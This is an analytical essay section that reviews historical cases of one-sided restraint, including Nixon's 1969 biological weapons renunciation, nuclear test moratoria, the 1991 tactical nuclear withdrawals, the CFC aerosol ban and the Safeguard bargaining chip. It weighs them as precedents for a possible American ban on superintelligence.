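On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. He limited American work on them to defence, such as immunization, and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of its stocks. He issued the decision to his officials as an order, the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), without a vote in Congress. Three months later another order extended it to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. Nixon asked for nothing in return and apparently did not discuss the step with Moscow first.

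A later president could have cancelled these orders with a signature. Reversing them became harder in practice from July 1971, when the United States began openly destroying its stocks and converting its facilities. The Soviet health minister accepted an invitation to visit a converted site.

The United States gave up little by ending its biological weapons program. The president's science advisers had concluded that biological weapons were slow, unreliable, unpredictable and of limited use for deterrence. The country still had a large nuclear arsenal, and Nixon kept its chemical weapons. He also faced protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, including a petition signed by 5,000 scientists. The CIA had warned in 1964 that even many less developed countries could acquire chemical or biological weapons, so a norm against them would benefit a nuclear power. The United States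 had good reasons to end the program regardless of what the Soviet Union did.

Soviet diplomats had insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, while Britain wanted to deal with biological weapons first. In August 1970 American diplomats reported signs that Moscow was moving towards the British approach. Moscow submitted a draft for a separate ban in 1971, and that August the two superpowers released identical texts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Bidgood and Revill think Nixon's decision helped build momentum for it, but Washington and Moscow also saw the talks as a step towards nuclear arms agreements, which mattered more to them.

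The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. It ran much of the work through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization with tens of thousands of employees. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The convention did not provide for inspectors, who might have discovered this sooner.

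The Soviet Union welcomed American restraint, signed a treaty and then cheated, which gives critics of an American AI ban a strong precedent. Historians disagree about why it cheated. Sergei Rogov, who headed a Russian institute for the study of the United States, later said that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them. If he is right, the Soviet Union cheated partly out of fear, and inspections of both countries might have helped. If Soviet leaders simply wanted an advantage, only inspections of the Soviet Union would have helped. The deception did limited harm because the United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A state that had banned its own superintelligence might have no comparable protection against a rival that secretly built one.

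### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 1996

In 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev halted nuclear testing. The United States stopped too, but in September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing on a very large scale and the Americans soon followed (Scoville, 1977). In 1963 the two countries and Britain nevertheless agreed on a treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground.

When Mikhail Gorbachev announced a new Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing in July 1985, many officials in the Reagan administration remembered that the Soviet Union had ended an earlier one in 1961. According to Jack Matlock, a former US ambassador to Moscow, they were determined "never to be taken in again". Gorbachev promised to stop testing from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. The United States kept testing, but Gorbachev renewed the moratorium several times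 and resumed Soviet tests only after an American test in February 1987. By then, the United States had conducted more than 20 tests since the moratorium began.

Gorbachev made a conditional commitment but did not carry out its threat for more than a year, so the Americans lost nothing by ignoring it. Carrying out the threat sooner probably would not have changed their policy either, because Reagan, in the terms used earlier, preferred racing together to pausing together. His administration was developing new nuclear weapons, and in December 1985 he concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.

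The Americans also doubted that Gorbachev was giving anything up. They thought the Soviet Union had run unusually many tests just before stopping, and that it wanted to hold back Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences. A Soviet paper written before the 1986 Reykjavik summit partly supports the second suspicion, as it discusses how limits on testing could reduce American advantages in space weapons. Gorbachev had also written to Reagan only a day before he told the world, which Matlock called typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Reagan's staff did much the same when they rushed out an invitation for Soviet experts to observe an American test so that they could announce it first.

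The Soviet moratorium may still have helped. American and Soviet experts met six times on testing between July 1986 and July 1987 and measured each other's explosions in 1988, and in 1990 their governments ratified two testing treaties from the 1970s. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium contributed by putting testing back on the agenda. However, Reagan had proposed visits to test sites in September 1984, before Gorbachev came to power, so some of this might have happened without Soviet restraint.

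Gorbachev's next attempt had a clearer effect. In October 1991 he announced another one-year halt to nuclear testing, which Yeltsin extended. The physicist Frank von Hippel, whom Bidgood and Revill cite, credits this halt with prompting members of both American parties to propose a law against testing. Relations were much warmer by then, and Congress, unlike Reagan, was willing to stop testing.

The Hatfield–Exon–Mitchell amendment is the nearest American precedent for a conditional ban. The version Senator Mark Hatfield introduced in August 1992 restricted nuclear testing through the budget, by barring the government from spending money on tests the section did not permit. President George H. W. Bush opposed the limits but signed them into law that October as part of a spending bill. The law stopped tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 before the end of September 1996. After that,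 according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, it forbade underground tests "unless a foreign state" conducted one. President Bill Clinton conducted none of the 15 tests.

Governments finished negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996 and opened it for signature on 24 September, six days before the deadline in the American law. The Clinton administration thought the law was helping. When two senators tried to loosen it that year, the administration warned that their amendment risked delaying or derailing the talks, according to the Congressional Record. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary said the moratorium had contributed significantly to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons. Both statements came from people defending a policy, and James Exon, the senator who read out O'Leary's, had helped write the law.

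Russia had already stopped testing before the law passed, so the law cannot explain Russian restraint. France halted its tests in 1992, ran a final series in 1995 and 1996, and then signed the treaty. China, the rival that matters most for AI, kept testing during nearly four years of American restraint. It conducted its last announced test in July 1996 and signed the treaty the day it opened for signature.

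American restraint may have helped to create a treaty that China felt it had to join, or China may have finished the tests it wanted and then accepted a ban that restricted it less. The timing fits both explanations. The end of the Cold War and the campaign to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1995, which gave the nuclear powers a reason to promise a test ban, would have pushed governments towards the treaty in any case.

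The law's trigger clause, in the U.S. Code's *Testing of nuclear weapons*, still lifts the prohibition if a foreign state tests. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, so on a literal reading the ban ended that year. North Korea tested six times from 2006 to 2017. The United States has not resumed testing, which suggests that its own preference not to test has restrained it more than the law has. The Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and it has never entered into force.

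Congress had written the clause so that a test by any foreign state would lift the ban. Such a test would be easy to recognize, since distant instruments can detect all but very small nuclear explosions. But the clause also let India free the United States from a ban intended mainly to influence larger powers. An AI law that lifted an American ban when *any* country trained a large model would have the same defect.

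### Nuclear withdrawals, 1991

On 27 September 1991 Bush announced that the United States would eliminate its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, remove tactical ones (those meant for use on or near a battlefield) from surface ships and attack submarines, and cancel several new missiles. He said he would do so whatever the Soviet Union did, and he invited Gorbachev to take matching steps. On 5 October Gorbachev announced similar cuts and went further on some points. Bush and Yeltsin each added to their countries' cuts the following January.

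The 1991 exchange took just over a week, whereas START, the first American-Soviet treaty to reduce long-range weapons, had taken more than a decade of talks. The exchange had large effects. Susan Koch reports that the American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, the country's largest reduction in so short a time.

Bush acted mainly because he feared for the safety of Soviet weapons. In August, hardliners had detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power, and during the coup Americans had wondered who controlled the arsenal. Bush's own cuts gave Gorbachev a reason to gather up scattered Soviet weapons while he still could. Bush did not need a bargain to get Gorbachev to do this, because the Soviet Union also benefited from keeping its weapons out of the wrong hands.

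Much of what each side gave up had lost its value. The US Navy already wanted to remove nuclear missiles from its surface ships, and Bush's national security adviser described one of the cancelled missiles as "a terrible program". The Soviet Union was running out of money, and a Soviet official estimated that Gorbachev's cuts would save 11 billion roubles. Some senior Soviet officials doubted that the American offer was genuine and had to be persuaded to respond. Gorbachev, however, had worked with Bush for years and had just signed START with him. Baglione (1997), in *Finishing START and Achieving Unilateral Reductions*, argues that neither the decline of Soviet power nor domestic politics alone can explain the cuts.

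The two governments had agreed no standards for carrying out their promises, according to a Carnegie Endowment commentary, and this weakness showed later. Koch says nobody outside Russia can be sure how far Moscow kept its promises. American estimates have since put Russia's tactical warheads at 1,000 to 2,000, while the United States has about 200. Either president could have withdrawn his pledge in a day, though rebuilding dismantled warheads would have taken much longer.

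Two more recent pledges, described in an annex to Bidgood and Revill's study, had less success. In one, after the United States announced in February 2019 that it would leave the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, Russia promised not to deploy such missiles until American ones appeared in the same regions, a condition that others could observe. President Vladimir Putin later offered mutual inspections. The United States did not discuss the idea until early 2022, and Russia ended the moratorium in August 2025. The Americans had accused Russia of already breaking the old treaty, so they had little reason to trust a new promise about the same missiles. Dmitry Stefanovich, the Russian analyst who gives this account, thinks the pledge still slowed the arms race in Europe for a time, but concedes that Russia may simply have been unable to build more missiles.

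In 2022 the United States promised not to conduct tests that destroy satellites with ground-launched missiles. Such tests scatter debris that endangers every country's spacecraft. The UN General Assembly endorsed the idea, and 54 companies in 17 countries backed such commitments, but Russia and China reacted negatively. The analyst Tong Zhao thinks they would have resisted less if another country had proposed it, and he suggests that Washington let countries outside the great-power rivalry lead such initiatives. On this view, China might be more receptive to an American ban on superintelligence if a country such as Brazil or Singapore had called for it first.

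### Aerosols, and a threat of trade barriers

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) endangered the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foams. In 1978 American regulators banned CFCs as propellants in nearly all aerosols. Of the historical cases, this one most resembles a domestic AI ban, because it bound private companies, responded to expert warnings about a global danger, and did not depend on what other countries did.

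Federal agencies made the rule under existing statutes and could have repealed it by the same procedure, but they had little reason to. Many consumers had already given up CFC sprays, and the replacement propellants were cheaper.

Canada, Norway and Sweden also restricted aerosols, but the European Community, the main competitor, cut its aerosol use by only 30 percent and capped its CFC production capacity at a level above its actual output. After treaty talks began in 1982, the United States and its allies eventually proposed a worldwide ban on aerosols, and the Community proposed a worldwide cap on capacity. Each side was proposing a measure that it had already taken and the other had not. The talks led to a 1985 convention without any limits on CFCs. Meanwhile, American companies sold more CFCs for other uses, which offset much of the gain from the aerosol ban.

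Two years later, in September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Several things had changed by then:

- British scientists reported in 1985 that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. They had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, but it made the danger harder to dismiss.
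- American producers expected stricter rules at home. In 1986 their trade association came out in favour of international limits, which would bind their European competitors too.
- Chemical companies, notably DuPont, thought they could develop substitutes if regulation created a market for them.
- In February 1987 Senators John Chafee and Max Baucus introduced bills to cut American production further and restrict imports from countries that did not take similar steps.

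Congress passed neither bill, so nobody can measure how much the threat mattered. Still, it was believable, because keeping out foreign goods made with CFCs would have helped American companies under a domestic limit. Schelling would have called it a warning, since the United States would have wanted to carry it out. The protocol then restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join.

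Supporters and critics of an AI ban can both use this history. In nine years, the aerosol ban won only cuts that the Europeans might have made anyway. But it showed that an industry could operate without CFCs, and American restrictions later gave that industry a reason to want a treaty. The trade threat resembles the reciprocity clause in Sanders's data centre bill. However, the 1987 bills threatened to close a market to other countries' goods, whereas his would deny them a product that China is learning to make for itself.

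### Building something to trade away

The opposite approach is to build a weapon and offer to give it up. In March 1969 Nixon proposed Safeguard, a missile system to defend American nuclear silos. Opponents thought it would not work and would speed up the arms race. On 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 on an amendment to stop it, and Vice President Spiro Agnew broke the tie in Safeguard's favor. In 1970 the administration also defended Safeguard as a bargaining chip, warning that cancelling it would weaken the American team in the ongoing arms talks with Moscow, and the Senate continued to fund it.

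In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to two defensive sites with 100 interceptors at each. The United States finished only one site, in North Dakota, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to shut it almost as soon as it was fully operational. The United States had obtained a limit on Soviet defenses by accepting limits on a system that its own legislators judged hardly worth running.

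This is good but not conclusive evidence that bargaining chips work. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to avoid an expensive missile defence contest with a richer country, and Nixon wanted Safeguard for reasons besides bargaining. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that his administration used the ABM negotiations to pursue disarmament, stability and advantage at once. The United States was also starting to put several warheads on each missile and might have traded this away, but the talks left it out. The United States went ahead, and the Soviet Union followed within five years. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences.

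The intermediate-range missiles of the 1980s are a stronger example of a bargaining chip. In 1979 NATO decided to station 572 new American missiles in Europe and offered to negotiate about them. When the first arrived in 1983, the Soviet Union walked out of the talks. Four years later, Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to destroy all their missiles of this type, and the Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many as the United States. The bargaining chip worked, but it did so after a period of acute fear of nuclear war and with a new Soviet leader who wanted better relations.

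In *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?* (Foreign Affairs, winter 1985), Schelling praised the ABM Treaty because it left both countries vulnerable to retaliation and so gave both a reason for restraint. But he called it "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control". He thought that after 1972 negotiators had become preoccupied with the number of weapons and with matching whatever the other side had, and it often looked to him as if the talks were driving the arms race. Michael Krepon, a historian of arms control, summarizes the article in a 2013 Arms Control Wonk piece of the same title.

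If two governments build weapons as bargaining chips, both end up with more weapons unless they make the trade. They may not make it, because a new programme gains supporters who want to keep it. The standard example is Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). In 1985 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that no conceivable Soviet offer would justify giving it up, and Reagan wrote in his diary that he would not trade it away. At Reykjavik in 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev came close to agreeing on sweeping cuts in nuclear weapons but failed because of their disagreement over SDI.

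Schelling also asked what to limit. He wanted each side to keep weapons that could survive an attack and strike back but could not destroy the other side's weapons first. A treaty that only reduced the number of weapons might make things worse. Similarly, a cap on computing power for AI might matter less than a rule about what people may build with it.

The bargaining-chip approach still has supporters, such as Cooper (2025), whose *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip?* argues for using it to gain leverage over Russia and China on nuclear arms. The approach is harder to apply to AI. Nixon could build part of Safeguard and stop without endangering anyone, but people who fear superintelligence think that completing it would be a disaster and that nobody knows how close a state can safely come. Supporters of using AI as a chip mostly want to trade a lead in AI, which a state can hold without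 building superintelligence.

### Comparing the cases

| Restraint | Who decided | Condition | How easily undone | What the other side did | What else explains it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US renounces biological weapons, 1969 | President | None | Easily ordered, slow to rebuild after 1971 | Signed a treaty in 1972 and secretly broke it | The weapons had little military value for the US |
| US bans most CFC aerosols, 1978 | Federal agencies, under statute | None | New regulations, but substitutes were cheaper | Europe made smaller cuts; treaty after nine years | Ozone hole, substitutes, threat of trade barriers |
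| USSR halts nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Soviet leadership | US restraint, which Moscow did not insist on | At once | US went on testing, later agreed on verification | US was modernizing and distrustful |
| US withdraws tactical nuclear weapons, 1991 | President | None | Easily ordered, slow to rebuild | USSR matched it in eight days; how fully is uncertain | Failed coup, Soviet poverty, good relations |
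| US limits nuclear tests, 1992 | Congress | From late 1996, no foreign tests | By repeal or by a foreign test | Russia had already stopped; China tested until 1996, then signed a treaty | End of the Cold War |
| Russia promises not to deploy missiles, 2019 | President | No US deployment in the same regions | At once | US did not reciprocate | US accused Russia of already cheating |
| US forswears anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Executive branch | None | At once | Russia and China reacted negatively | Rivalry with the US |
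| *For comparison:* US builds Safeguard, 1969–72 | President and Congress | Soviet limits in return | By cancelling it | Accepted limits in the ABM Treaty | USSR also wanted to avoid the cost |

When a state restrained itself, its rival usually followed if it wanted the same thing, but not otherwise. Gorbachev reciprocated in 1991 because he wanted Soviet weapons secured as much as Bush did. Reagan wanted to continue nuclear testing, so Gorbachev's earlier pause in testing could not persuade him to stop. This fits the game theory, which predicts that one-sided restraint works when the other side already prefers mutual restraint. But a government's preferences are easier to identify after it has acted, so the pattern is weaker evidence than it looks.

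Bidgood and Revill draw on their three cases to suggest that states talk privately to the rival before any announcement, act when both sides have reached a similar stage in developing their weapons, and choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. Governments have often found restraint easier once their programmes had levelled off, as in 1991. By that standard, now is a bad time for restraint in AI, because American and Chinese companies are still expanding fast.

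The advice on reversibility rests on little evidence. Bush's cuts were harder to reverse than Gorbachev's moratorium and got a better response, but Gorbachev also trusted Bush, while Gorbachev was almost unknown in Washington in 1985. Bidgood and Revill name five factors that influence whether such a step succeeds, but three cases are too few to separate their effects. They say that their findings may not generalize.

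William Rose (1988), in *U.S. Unilateral Arms Control Initiatives*, examined six occasions when the United States held back from testing, producing or deploying a weapon in the hope that the Soviet Union would do the same. Some of these initiatives succeeded and others failed. He tested whether the difference depended on how the two sides bargained, what the Soviet Union stood to gain or lose by reciprocating, and its situation at home and abroad. The mixed results count against both simple positions in the AI debate, that a rival will always exploit restraint and that it will always reciprocate.

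Historians also tend to study famous cases, and restraint often became famous because a treaty followed. The list above therefore probably makes going first look more effective than it is, though the two recent failures correct this a little. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a rival's quiet restraint leaves few traces. India and Pakistan have both refrained from nuclear tests since 1998, through repeated crises, without any treaty between them to forbid testing.

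The largest gap in the evidence is that none of these states gave up a technology its leaders thought would decide the balance of power, which is how many American politicians see superintelligence. The United States gave up biological weapons it considered nearly useless, aerosol propellants with cheaper substitutes, and short-range nuclear weapons that its own navy partly wanted gone. American officials thought Gorbachev had already finished his tests when he stopped testing. So the cases are most informative about steps that require little sacrifice from the state taking them. Someone who believes, like Casar, that winning the race means going over a cliff would also see banning superintelligence as a small sacrifice.

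### How AI differs

Other countries could check some of these promises from a distance. Seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect most underground nuclear explosions, although very small or deliberately muffled ones may go undetected. In 1986 Moscow let American scientists set up instruments near its main test site. Nobody could monitor biological research this way, and the Soviet Union hid a vast biological weapons programme for years. AI falls between the two, because outsiders can see a large data centre but not what its chips are doing.

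Christopher Park, who contributed to the annex on recent initiatives, describes a similar problem in biology, where the same laboratory work can serve defence or attack. More openness may not reassure a suspicious rival, who cannot tell which purpose the work serves. Park suggests that a government could show how it oversees its secret research, including who reviews the work and who in government can see it, rather than try to prove that it has no weapons. The United States could do the same for classified AI projects without revealing the projects themselves. That would address some of China's likely doubts about secret American programmes.

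In most of these cases, governments were restraining themselves. Nixon could order his own army to destroy its biological weapons. Private companies build the most capable AI systems, so a president who wanted to stop them for long would probably need a law, and the companies could campaign against it. Only in the CFC case did a government restrain its own industry, and companies that expected tougher rules at home eventually lobbied for worldwide ones. AI companies under an American ban would have the same motive to seek a treaty, but also a motive to seek repeal. CFC producers had less reason to seek repeal once they expected to profit from substitutes. AI companies could sell their existing models during a ban, but superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

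Speed may be the most important difference between these cases and AI. The convention on biological weapons came more than two years after Nixon's renunciation, the test-ban treaty nearly four years after the American law, and the Montreal Protocol nine years after the aerosol ban. States could wait that long because a rival that kept going gained little. The roughly 20 American tests during Gorbachev's moratorium did not leave the Soviet Union defenceless, since it still had thousands of warheads. In Gan's calibration, by contrast, a follower that keeps racing catches up with a paused leader in 12 months. Only the 1991 exchange was fast enough to fit within that time, and it took place between two leaders who trusted each other, over weapons that neither much wanted to keep.
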